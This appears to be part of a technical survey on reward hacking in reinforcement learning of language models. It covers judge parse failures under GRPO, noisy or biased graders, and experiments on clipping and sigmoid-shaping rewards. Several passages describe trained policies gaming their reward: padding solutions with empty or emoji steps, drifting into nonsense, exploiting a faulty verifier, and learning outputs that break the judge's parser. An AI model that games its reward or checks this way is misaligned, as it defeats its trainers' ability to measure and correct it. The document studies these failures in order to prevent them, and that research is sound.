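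El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail of the gap between goal and measure determines whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful. A follow-up, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), drops the independence assumption. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) leaves the reward unchanged and replaces the KL divergence in the penalty with the related Rényi divergence. This limits how strongly the optimum favours extreme rewards and rules out unbounded inflation for a broad class of tails.

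### A zero in a group of good responses

A default reward looks harmless because it adds nothing, but GRPO compares it with the rest of the group. Picture eight responses that all deserve 0.8. The judge's reply for one of them is missing a brace, so that response gets 0. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the advantages for any group of $N$ in which $k$ responses share the higher of two rewards:

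$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{N-k}}$$

If seven of eight responses earn 0.8 and the eighth gets zero, the normalized advantages are +0.38 for each of the seven and −2.65 for the eighth. The update therefore pushes down a good response seven times as hard as it pushes up each of the others. (Software that computes the standard deviation with $N-1$ instead of $N$ gives +0.35 and −2.47.) The advantages would be the same if the seven had earned 0.05, because the 0.8 cancels out of the formula.

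Without the parse failure, every reward in this group would have equalled the group's mean, so the group would have produced no update. The standard deviation would also have been zero, and software adds a tiny constant or sets the advantages to zero to avoid dividing by it. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-dependent part of the GRPO loss then has no gradient whatever the policy's weights, so only the KL penalty, if there is one, still acts. A single malformed reply instead produces a full-sized update that contains no information about quality. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses groups made by deliberately adding zeros to a set of perfect responses. Adding more zeros increases each good response's advantage, but the paper warns that larger advantages do not mean better performance.

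In a mixed group, the zero also distorts the other responses' advantages. Suppose the eight responses deserve scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. With correct scores, the advantages range from +1.34 to −1.34, and each 0.7 gets −0.45. If one of the 0.9s fails to parse, its advantage drops to −2.46 and those of the 0.7s rise to +0.24, so training reinforces two responses whose correct scores are below average. Reward clipping cannot prevent this, because zero is within the allowed range.

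### When zero is a prize or a tax

Let a response deserve the reward $r$ and fail to parse with probability $f$, in which case it gets the default $r_0$. Its expected reward is

$$(1-f)\,r + f\,r_0 \;=\; r - f\,(r - r_0)$$

A parsing failure lowers a response's reward if $r$, the reward it would otherwise have received, is above the default, and raises it if $r$ is below. When every reward lies between 0 and 1, a default of zero can never raise the reward.

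Many reward scales go below zero, so an unparseable output that gets 0 can score higher than a wrong answer. For example, a wrong answer to a hard question might earn −1. If three of four responses are wrong and the fourth breaks the parser and gets 0, the fourth has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58 each, so the policy learns to produce whatever broke the parser. The safe default is at or below the worst ordinary reward. *C-GRPO* (2026) sets such a default for one kind of bad output. Its checker normally gives rewards of 0 or 1, but it gives −1 to responses with fewer than five tokens or fewer than eight different characters.

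If all responses fail equally often and the default is zero, the formula multiplies every expected reward by the same $1-f$, and their ranking is unchanged. The ranking can change if failures depend on style. For instance, answers with code or quotation marks may break the judge's JSON more often, because the judge copies bits of them into its reply. If such answers deserve 0.8 and fail 20% of the time, they earn 0.64 on average. Plain answers that deserve 0.7 and fail 2% of the time earn 0.686. The policy will drift towards plain answers although they are worse, and the reward curve will show steady improvement. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2025) describes the same kind of error in answer parsers, which often reject mathematically equivalent fractions or unusual formatting.

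### Zero, retry, repair and masking

A developer could also ask the judge again, try to recover the score from the malformed reply, or mask the response. In the mixed group, where the failed response deserved 0.9, the results would be:

| Treatment | Failed response | Responses scored 0.7 | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2.46 | +0.24 | Punishes good responses for the judge's errors |
| Retry, and the second reply parses | +1.34 | −0.45 | The judge may fail the same way again |
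| Repair, and the score is recovered | +1.34 | −0.45 | The program may pick up the wrong number |
| Masking | No update | −0.28 | Bad responses can escape a penalty |

Retrying works best when failures are random. If 3% of replies fail independently, one retry cuts the failure rate to 0.09%. At a temperature near zero, however, the judge will tend to repeat the same malformed reply, so retrying helps less unless the second attempt uses a higher temperature or a different prompt. Retries can also bias the scores. If harsh verdicts tend to be longer and get cut off more often, the replies that parse will be too generous on average.

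Repairing a broken reply requires no extra judge call, but a lenient program has to guess which number in the reply is the score, and some of the reply's text may come from the policy's own answer.

Masking treats an unparseable judge output as missing data, which is right if parsing failures are unrelated to response quality. Otherwise, the policy can avoid a negative advantage for a response that would have scored badly by making the judge's output unparseable. Masking is safer than a zero default on a scale with negative rewards, because it doesn't reward such a response. On a scale from 0 to 1, where zero is the lowest reward, masking is more lenient than a zero default.

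In theory, the best way to handle judge errors seems to be to retry first and give the lowest reward to any response that still fails. Retrying makes random failures very rare, and the lowest reward means that a response that reliably breaks the judge gains nothing. Legitimate responses are still penalized if their awkward style makes the judge fail. When the policy being trained leaves out the final answer, zero is the correct score, and neither a retry nor a default is needed.

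### Random errors and steady ones

Write the judge's score as the deserved reward plus an error, $\hat r_i = r_i + \xi_i$. If the error averages zero for every response, and the program subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, then

$$E\big[\hat r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\hat r)\big] = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)$$

If the judge's noise averages to zero for each response, the average update points the same way as with a perfect judge, but individual updates vary more, so the policy needs more of them to learn the same thing. A bias does not average out. If the judge adds 0.2 to every answer that opens with a summary, the policy learns to open with summaries. The 0.2 cancels only if every response in the group receives it.

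*Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines an error as random if it does not depend on the particular response once true correctness is fixed, and as systematic if it depends on something like format or a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

Random noise can still do harm by flipping the sign of an advantage. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) sets out how often independent errors do this. In a group of eight, a response one standard deviation from the mean gets the wrong sign about 14% of the time if the judge's errors vary as much as true quality does, and about 30% of the time if they vary twice as much. Most responses lie closer to the mean, so they get the wrong sign more often.

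For graders that only pass or fail a response, El Mansouri and colleagues reduce the effect of random errors to one factor. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of bad responses that pass and $\rho^-$ the share of good ones that fail. A good response earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a bad one $\rho^+$, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A judge that passes 20% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones has a $J$ of 0.7. In the model of Rad and colleagues, when $J$ is positive, the share of bad responses shrinks towards zero and noise affects only the speed. When $J$ is zero, the share has no systematic trend, and when $J$ is negative, bad responses take over. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial noise and found the switch at $J = 0$, as predicted.

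El Mansouri and colleagues, by contrast, prove that noise leads to a strictly worse final policy, however long training lasts. The results differ because their model includes a KL penalty, which Rad and colleagues leave out of their core model. Noise shrinks the reward gap, and with a penalty this has the same effect as raising β. If 20% of answers are correct at the start and β is 0.5, the optimum formula gives 65% correct with a perfect grader but only 50% with a $J$ of 0.7. The claim that noise only slows learning therefore holds for runs without a KL penalty, which have become common.

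Dividing by the standard deviation can let zero-mean judge noise reverse the direction of learning. For example, a judge might always give response A 0.6, but give response B 1 with probability 55% and 0 otherwise. B averages 0.55, so A is better. In a group of two, however, the division turns any difference into +1 and −1. B scores higher 55% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.10 and the policy learns to prefer it. The effect fades in large groups, where the standard deviation varies less from one sample to the next. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds a related bias when models learn to predict random outcomes. The division biases the estimated advantage in a way that depends on the policy, whereas the estimate without it is proportional to the true advantage.

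Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies noise on prompts where the responses hardly differ. If eight answers are equally good and the judge wavers between 0.69 and 0.71, GRPO scales those meaningless differences up to ordinary size. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the resulting scatter of the updates, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trained recommendation systems, cites this amplification as a reason to normalise over a whole batch.

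These theoretical models treat grading errors as independent and random, but real graders tend to repeat the same errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models on arithmetic with both random and systematic errors. Systematic false negatives acted much like random noise, while systematic false positives could stall training early or make performance collapse. This fits the theory, because the policy can learn to repeat a trick that the grader wrongly accepts. Even completely random rewards can affect performance in practice. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an earlier finding that they produced large gains on a maths benchmark through a side effect of GRPO's ratio clipping.

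### What a low temperature does to a verdict

Lowering the judge's temperature reduces random error, but it also changes the average score. If a judge answers with one token, "yes" for a reward of 1 or "no" for 0, a temperature of 0.1 raises the odds of "yes" to the tenth power. Odds of 1.5 to 1 become about 58 to 1, which is why the 60% verdict in the earlier example rose to 98%.

| Chance of "yes" at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.1 |
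|---|---|
| 90% | practically 100% |
| 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 88% |
| 45% | 12% |
| 40% | 2% |

Lowering the judge's temperature works roughly like rounding its probability of approving a response to 0 or 1. If the judge approves two responses with probabilities of 60% and 90% at temperature 1, their expected rewards differ by 0.3, but at temperature 0.1 they differ by less than 0.02. For two responses at 45% and 55%, the same change in temperature increases the difference from 0.1 to 0.76.

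Low-temperature judging has mixed effects on reward exploitation because it hides weak biases on clear-cut cases but magnifies any bias that tips a close one. A trick that raises the chance of a favorable verdict from 40% to 60% at temperature 1 raises it by about 97 percentage points at temperature 0.1. A trick that raises it from 10% to 30% at temperature 1 has practically no effect at 0.1.

*The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to argue that temperature leaves the ranking of verdicts unchanged, so it should mainly affect variance and reproducibility and have little effect on average accuracy. Temperature does leave the most likely verdict unchanged, but it changes the average reward, which is what the policy trains on. The paper also notes that a judge that reasons before its verdict can reach quite different conclusions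 from one sample to the next, which the one-token formula does not cover.

Two other methods reduce the noise and keep the 60%. The program can draw several verdicts at temperature 1 and average them. One verdict has a variance of 0.24, and the mean of eight has a variance of 0.03 at eight times the cost. Or it can read the probabilities directly, if the judge's software exposes them. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no":

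$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{\sum_{v \in \text{yes}} q(v)}{\sum_{v \in \text{yes}} q(v) + \sum_{v \in \text{no}} q(v)}$$

This takes one call and has no sampling noise. The paper describes the sampled verdict as a "one-bit degradation" of this number.

The same applies to scores on a scale. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that a judge that splits its probability between 4 and 5 and a judge that puts it all on 4 can both report 4, although their expected scores differ. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the mean of the judge's distribution was more accurate than its most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Neither averaging nor reading probabilities removes bias, so if the judge's 60% should have been 20%, both methods still return 60%.

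### Averaging over a rubric's criteria

A rubric offers another way to reduce noise, because its total is already an average. Bhattarai and colleagues assume that the judge's error on each criterion, as a fraction of that criterion's weight, has mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and that the errors are independent. With weights $w_j$ the variance of the final reward is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

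$M_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of criteria. Ten criteria of equal weight count as ten. Three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2 give $100/38$, or about 2.6. A rubric with one criterion worth 10 points and nine worth 1 point each gives about 3.3, because the large criterion dominates the total.

The independence assumption is a strong one here, because the judge writes all the criterion scores in a single reply. A judge impressed by an answer's confident tone will probably be generous on several criteria at once. If every pair of errors has correlation $c$, the variance becomes

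$$\tau^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{M_{\text{eff}}}\right)$$

With ten equally weighted criteria and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the error variance of the average score is $0.37\,\tau^2$, where $\tau^2$ is the error variance of a single criterion. Independent errors would give $0.1\,\tau^2$. At this correlation, the variance cannot fall below $0.3\,\tau^2$, however many criteria the rubric has. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that averaging does not eliminate correlated and systematic errors. Scoring each criterion in a separate call might lower the correlation, but every call would still go to the same model with the same biases.

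### A judge that gives everyone the same score

A judge can be perfectly repeatable and still useless for training. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a planner to write out reasoning, which a second, frozen model turned into an answer. Half of the reward depended on whether the answer was correct, and the other half was a quality score for the reasoning multiplied by how much the reasoning raised the frozen model's success rate.

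They prove what happens if a judge supplies the quality score and gives every response the same value $c$. With $q$ for the success rate with the reasoning and $q_0$ for the rate without it, the expected reward is

$$0.5\,(1 + c)\,q - 0.5\,c\,q_0$$

The first term is a positive multiple of the success rate. The second is the same for every response to a problem, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The judge therefore has no effect on the ranking of responses or on training. If the judge had supplied the whole reward, there would have been no update.

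Han and colleagues came close to this case in practice when they used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. It gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 logged samples. The planner trained with this judge solved 51.5% of coding problems, compared with 52.3% for a planner trained only on correct answers and 54.9% for one whose quality scores came from a specially trained reward model.

A low temperature would not help such a judge, and could make it worse by rounding an uncertain 9 up to a 10. A cap set too low produces the same flat scores, even if the reward model had distinguished the responses. The remaining differences can still do harm when scores are nearly uniform. If 95.5% of scores are perfect and the exceptions fall at random, about 31% of groups of eight contain at least one exception. If the judge's score is the whole reward, a single 0.9 among seven perfect scores gets an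 advantage of −2.65, the same as a zero would.

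## Experiments on clipping and bounding the reward

Limiting each score does not necessarily limit the total. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, when they used PPO to train Qwen models on maths problems. They rewarded correct final answers and also used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be right. The policy's reward included the sum of these step scores.

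The policy learned to write more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Solve", which scored 0.93, then steps of a single word or emoji. The whole response earned 146.42, although a correct answer was worth only 5. Even an emoji scored 0.20, and because no step can score below zero, adding a step never lowers the total.

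The labels used to train the reward model may explain why it rewarded empty steps. A step was labeled correct if a second model, continuing from that point, reached the right answer in at least one of eight attempts. Adding a step containing only "Step done" to a sound solution makes it no harder to finish, so the step would pass this test.

### Clip and Delta

Gao, Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Write $u_k$ for the score of step $k$ in a solution with $K$ steps. Their Clip method replaces it with

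$$\min(u_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0 and a step that scores 0.3 earns −0.5. The subtraction is essential. If the program only capped the scores at 0.8, fifty extra steps could still add 40 points. After the subtraction they can add nothing, and an emoji that scores 0.20 costs 0.6.

The Delta method subtracts the next step's score from each step's own:

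$$\text{reward}_k = \begin{cases} u_k - u_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ u_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

The last step earns nothing here because the check of the final answer already covers it. Adding up the rewards from step $k$ onwards gives

$$(u_k - u_{k+1}) + (u_{k+1} - u_{k+2}) + \dots + (u_{K-2} - u_{K-1}) + u_{K-1} = u_k$$

The sum is telescoping: every score after $u_k$ appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so only $u_k$ remains. If five steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, their rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0, which add up to 0.9. Adding a hundred empty steps at the end would not change the total.

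Before training with these rewards, the researchers padded existing solutions with nonsense or repeated steps and compared the total rewards. Delta kept the total bounded, and Clip lowered it further as the padding grew. Two common alternatives, a fixed penalty per step and an average over steps, could still give a padded solution a higher reward than the original.

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and measured its accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. "Greedy" means the model always picks its most likely next token, and "sampled" means it draws tokens at temperature 1.

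| Reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With raw step scores, after one epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Rewarding the model with raw step scores made it much worse than it had been before training. The table understates this decline because it shows the result after the first epoch (one pass through the training data), and performance deteriorated later. The results for Clip and Delta are from the end of five epochs. Standardising the step scores only delayed the decline, with greedy accuracy falling from 29.66% after two epochs to 12.36% after five.

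Clip and Delta prevented the collapse but added little beyond that. Accuracy was 0.86 points higher with both than with the correct-answer reward, and 0.28 points lower with Clip alone. Because MATH has 5,000 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.65 points. Results across models are better evidence of a small benefit. Gao, Xu and colleagues trained six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and combining Clip and Delta raised sampled accuracy on MATH by 0.4 to 1.8 points in all six. Greedy accuracy rose in five and fell in one.

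### The sigmoid as a soft limit

In those runs a program checked the final answers, so the policy had a sound reward to fall back on. A chatbot usually has no such checker, and the reward model supplies the whole signal. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, studied this case in a paper first released in 2025. Their method, Preference As Reward, first subtracts a reference score $r_{\text{ref}}$, which is the reward model's score for the starting model's response to the same prompt. It then applies the sigmoid function:

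$$r' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the new reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the policy's response is better than the starting model's. By default, the method averages this probability over ten reference responses, though using a single response worked about as well.

The sigmoid keeps the reward between 0 and 1 and flattens gradually. Raising a response from 0 to 1 point above the reference adds 0.23 to its reward, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. With a hard clip at 5, the second increase would add nothing. At the KL penalty strength of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, the formula for the optimal policy implies that the increase from 5 to 6 would multiply a response's odds by only 2.3 with the sigmoid, compared with $e^{200}$ without it.

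The paper supports the method with two theorems about variance. The first concerns the return $G$, the sum of all rewards still to come, in which each token of delay shrinks a reward by a factor $\gamma$. If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ is below 1, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof relies on $G$ lying within $1/(1-\gamma)$ of zero, and on the variance of any quantity confined to an interval being at most a quarter of the interval's squared width. The variance of $G$ matters for PPO because a value function that predicts $G$ poorly distorts the advantages. However, the training runs used a $\gamma$ of exactly 1, where the bound is infinite, so the theorem does not cover them. In those runs, the shaped reward still has a variance of at most 0.25, because it lies between 0 and 1 and arrives only once, at the last token. The KL penalty adds some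 variance at every token, which this bound does not cover.

The second theorem compares the sigmoid reward with random rewards that have the same average, such as a noisy grader that gives a response 1 with the probability in the sigmoid formula and 0 otherwise. All of these rewards produce the same average update, but using the probability itself as the reward gives the update the least variance, because no randomness remains once the prompt and response are fixed. The theorem does not show that a sigmoid is better than a clip, since a clipped reward has a different average and is not part of the comparison.

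### After one epoch and at the best checkpoint

Fu and colleagues compared their method with others by using PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. Their main dataset, UltraFeedback, supplied about 33,000 training examples. The reward model was the same size as the policy and identified the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. They deducted points for responses longer than 300 tokens.

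The comparison included two simple ways of limiting the reward. Running-mean clipping keeps the reward within one standard deviation of its running mean:

$$r' = \min(\max(r,\; \mu - s),\; \mu + s)$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards seen during training, and both change as training goes on. Min-max scaling uses the lowest and highest rewards seen so far:

$$r' = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

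The language model DeepSeek-V3 judged the trained policies against the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The table shows length-controlled win rates, which correct for a judge's preference for longer answers. A policy as good as the starting model would score 50%.

| Reward | After one epoch | At the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Running-mean clipping | 0.0% | 70.6% |
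| Standardised by running mean | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Weight average of five reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Sigmoid of the centred reward | 70.8% | 69.4% |

With the unchanged reward, the policy collapsed. When a user asked for help with slides on chip design in aerospace, it responded with florid nonsense about mosaics and cosmic threads. Running-mean clipping did just as badly, and its responses were more than three times as long as the starting model's. Only min-max scaling performed nearly as well as the sigmoid. According to the paper's abstract, the sigmoid won by at least 5 percentage points, but in the table its lead over min-max scaling is 3.8 points.

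In the last column, by contrast, every method did about equally well, including no shaping at all. This column compares each method's best checkpoint, meaning the saved version of the policy with the highest win rate on the researchers' own test prompts. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, and the spread from 69% to 72% is weak evidence of which method is best. The sigmoid policy scored slightly higher at the end of the epoch than at the checkpoint selected as its best.

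Shaping the reward therefore delayed the decline but did not improve the best policy, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. One reason, according to *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that reward clipping, KL penalties and early stopping all limit how much a policy can gain without distinguishing earned reward from exploitation. The delay is still useful because developers who can't measure true quality at every checkpoint can't tell from the proxy reward when quality peaks. If the policy stays good for longer, stopping at the wrong time does less harm.

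When the researchers extended training to two epochs, min-max scaling and the averaged reward models failed too, but the sigmoid did not. They still expect exploitation to appear if training continues long enough. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise concludes that reshaping the reward fails under very aggressive optimisation, and recommends combining it with limits on how far the policy can drift.

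Bounding the reward was not enough by itself to prevent exploitation, even within one epoch. One sigmoid tested rises slowly at first and is steepest 3 points above the reference score, where the reward model estimates a 95% chance that the response is better than the reference. Like the plain sigmoid, it stays between 0 and 1, but the policy trained with it learned less at first and exploited the reward later. The plain sigmoid is steepest at the reference score, where most responses start. The reward model's estimates were also more reliable there, since they matched DeepSeek-V3's judgments fairly well until the estimated chance of winning passed about 80%.

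The log-sigmoid is an older relative of this method. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, mainly for training with several reward models at once. As Fu and colleagues present it, the reward is

$$r' = \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{85})}}$$

where $r_{85}$ is a high reference score, the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores. This reward can never exceed 0, but it has no lower limit. A response 3 points above the reference gets −0.05 and one 3 points below gets −3.05. When a program adds the log-sigmoids of a helpfulness score and a safety score, a very helpful answer therefore cannot make up for being unsafe. In the Gemma experiment the log-sigmoid had the highest figure at the best checkpoint but fell below the starting model by the end of the epoch. It levels off at a higher score than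 the plain sigmoid does, which may have left the policy more to gain from exploiting high rewards.

### Fixed and moving limits

In a separate test, Fu and colleagues capped the reward at a fixed ceiling, such as 5, and trained for two epochs. Lowering the ceiling reduced exploitation, which running-mean clipping had failed to do. Raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced exploitation. Fu and colleagues do not report benchmark scores for these runs, so a fixed ceiling cannot be ranked against the methods in the table.

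This is probably because a ceiling based on the running mean rises with the policy's scores, though this is an inference. Suppose the mean and standard deviation are both 1, so the ceiling is 2. As the policy learns to score 2, the mean moves towards 2 and the ceiling towards 3, and nothing stops this from continuing. In the Gemma runs, exploitation began when the proxy reward reached about 6, and the moving ceiling would reach 6 once the mean reached 5. A fixed ceiling of 5 removes the incentive before that point. If so, running-mean clipping would slow the policy without stopping it, much as PPO's ratio clipping does.

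Two other explanations are possible. A band of one standard deviation on either side of the mean is narrow. If scores followed a bell curve, it would clip about a third of them and hide many real differences in quality. The moving band also changes the reward for the same response over time, which makes returns harder for the value function to predict. A run with the mean and standard deviation frozen at their initial values would help separate these explanations, because its band would be equally narrow but would not move.

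Min-max scaling also uses moving quantities, but it always returns a number between 0 and 1. When an exploit earns a record score, the range it divides by grows, so the differences between other scores shrink. The KL penalty is not rescaled, so it becomes stronger relative to the reward. If raw scores range from −4 to 8, dividing by 12 makes the penalty 12 times as strong in relative terms. The sigmoid has a similar effect because its slope is never more than a quarter. Some of the benefit of both methods may therefore come from a relatively stronger KL penalty. The comparison cannot rule this out because the penalty was not adjusted to match each reward scale.

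If that is right, the results fit the finding of Gao, Schulman and Hilton that a KL penalty acts like early stopping. All the policies would follow roughly the same path during training, but those with bounded rewards would move along it more slowly.

The reward at which a model becomes unreliable also determines whether a software package's default limit is low enough. The Gemma reward model became unreliable at around 6, so OpenRLHF's default limit of 10 would probably have been too high.

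### The same test under GRPO

Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRPO, using groups of five responses, and saw no exploitation even with the unchanged reward. Min-max scaling and standardising made no difference, because GRPO already normalises the rewards. The sigmoid, which also changes the relative gaps between responses, did slightly better late in training. Win rates eventually fell in these runs, but the proxy reward fell too, so this was not over-optimisation in the usual sense.

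They suggest that GRPO was safe because it has no value function for large rewards to disrupt. That may be true in their setup, but GRPO is not safe in general. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO to train policies against a faulty verifier that either accepted or rejected each response. Average acceptance on test problems rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. This happened with all five random seeds, after only 320 sampled responses per run.

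Clipping this two-valued reward would have changed nothing. The exploit was also common before this training began, when more than half of the responses that the verifier accepted were wrong. In the Gemma experiment, by contrast, the policy had to move some distance before it found scores that were too high, so a limit on high scores could hinder that exploit.

### Fixed clipping ranges in ODIN

Researchers at Nvidia and the University of Maryland tested fixed clipping ranges more broadly in *ODIN* (2024). They were concerned that their policies learned to write longer answers without improving them. They trained Vicuna-7B, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 judge its answers to 300 prompts against the original model's. GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers, so they plotted each policy's score against the average length of its answers and looked for settings that scored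 higher at the same length.

The PPO experiments clipped the reward model's score to the range from −2 to 2 or from −4 to 4, or left it unclipped, in combination with different learning rates, KL penalties, ratio-clipping limits and batch sizes. When responses were about as long as the original model's, a well-chosen range gave better scores than no clipping. A suitable range also helped with ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a value function, but a range from −1 to 1 could hold back learning because it hid real differences between good answers. The paper concludes that "careful tuning is required to use reward clipping successfully in practice".

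Reward clipping also changed the effect of other settings. The strength of the KL penalty mattered a good deal without reward clipping but made little difference with it at lengths near the original model's, as one would expect if both were restraining the same behaviour. The best limit for ratio clipping also became harder to identify. A smaller limit had helped when rewards were unclipped, but with reward clipping 0.1 and 0.4 both beat 0.2, which looks more like noise than a rule.

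The paper's main proposal was to change the reward model itself. The researchers gave it two outputs, trained one to capture everything related to length, and used only the other to train policies. These policies scored higher at almost every length than policies trained with an ordinary reward model plus clipping or a length penalty, even though the ordinary setup had a larger tuning budget. The two-output model was nearly as accurate on preference data as the ordinary one, at 69.2% compared with 70.1%.

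This success did not carry over to the Gemma experiment, where Fu and colleagues trained a policy with their own version of the two-output reward model. At the end of the epoch, the policy had a win rate of 0.0% and the longest answers of any method. Differences in the models, data or implementation could explain this. Results for clipping ranges may be just as hard to transfer, since reward models differ in scale.

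### Little or no effect in two other systems

The clipping range hardly seems to matter in some systems. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a reward model alongside the policy. The reward model learned from experts' worked solutions to tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning, and it gave each token a reward. They clipped these rewards to prevent unstable updates and tried six clipping settings with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

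| Range of token rewards | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 54% |
| −1 to 1 | 57% |
| −3 to 3 | 54% |
| −5 to 5 | 58% |
| −10 to 10 | 52% |
| No clipping | 58% |

Training without clipping tied for first place, and the other results follow no pattern. The researchers call clipping "a secondary design choice". In the last two rows, accuracy was 6 points lower with clipping at 10 than without clipping, although a range that wide should seldom affect anything. These token rewards are log-odds, so a reward of 10 corresponds to a probability of 99.995%. The 95% confidence intervals, 51% to 54% and 56% to 60%, do not overlap, but they reflect only the choice of test problems. The gap is probably due to chance differences between training runs. If so, an effect of a few points in either direction would be too small to detect from this table.

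Clipping also has less exploitation to prevent in this system. Fanconi and colleagues updated the reward model three times for every policy update and included the policy's latest solutions in its training examples. An exploit may therefore soon stop working, whereas a frozen reward model can be fooled in the same way throughout training. They also kept a KL penalty in every run.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, bounded the reward by redefining it. They trained models to answer questions about long documents and to quote relevant passages while reasoning. A frozen 4-billion-parameter model then measured how surprising each quotation was, as an average negative log-probability per token, with and without the question and document in view. Write $L_0$ for the surprise without them and $L_1$ for the surprise with them. The absolute reward is $L_0 - L_1$, which has no upper limit.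 The relative reward is

$$1 - \frac{L_1}{L_0}$$

which can never exceed 1. If the document reduces the surprise of an ordinary sentence from 4 to 1, the absolute reward is 3 and the relative reward is 0.75. For an obscure passage that goes from 8 to 4, the absolute reward rises to 4, but the relative reward falls to 0.5. According to Yu and colleagues, policies exploited the absolute reward by quoting wordy or obscure text.

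On LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 32.80% when trained only on the format and correctness of its answers. Adding the absolute reward gave 32.41%, and adding the relative reward gave 36.23%. A third version gave a reward of 1 to quotations with a relative reward above 0.5 and 0 to the rest, and reached 34.10%. The 4-billion-parameter model also did best with the relative reward, at 35.44%.

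The relative reward beat the absolute one by 3.8 points for both models, but the bound may not be the cause. Dividing by $L_0$ also changes which quotations earn the most, so an absolute reward with a cap would be a better test of bounding alone. The 0-or-1 version had the tightest range and still did worse, probably because it treated moderately useful and very useful quotations alike. The relative reward has no lower limit, and the main results were achieved without one. The benchmark has only 503 questions, which gives a score near 36% a standard error of about 2 points, so adding a lower limit would have to help a lot for the benefit to show up clearly.

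### Lowering the reward where the model is unsure

Clipping acts on high scores whether or not they are deserved. A pessimistic reward model lowers scores that have little support, such as those for responses unlike its training data, and can leave well-supported high scores unchanged. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model without a KL penalty exploited it. With a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic, policies did better without the penalty than with it, although they moved far from the starting model. A conference version, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, adds that the pessimistic model had little bias toward long responses. This approach comes closer than clipping to separating deserved rewards from exploited ones, but it requires an extra round of training and could lower the reward for a good answer because its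 style is unlike the training data.

### Small models, single runs and model judges

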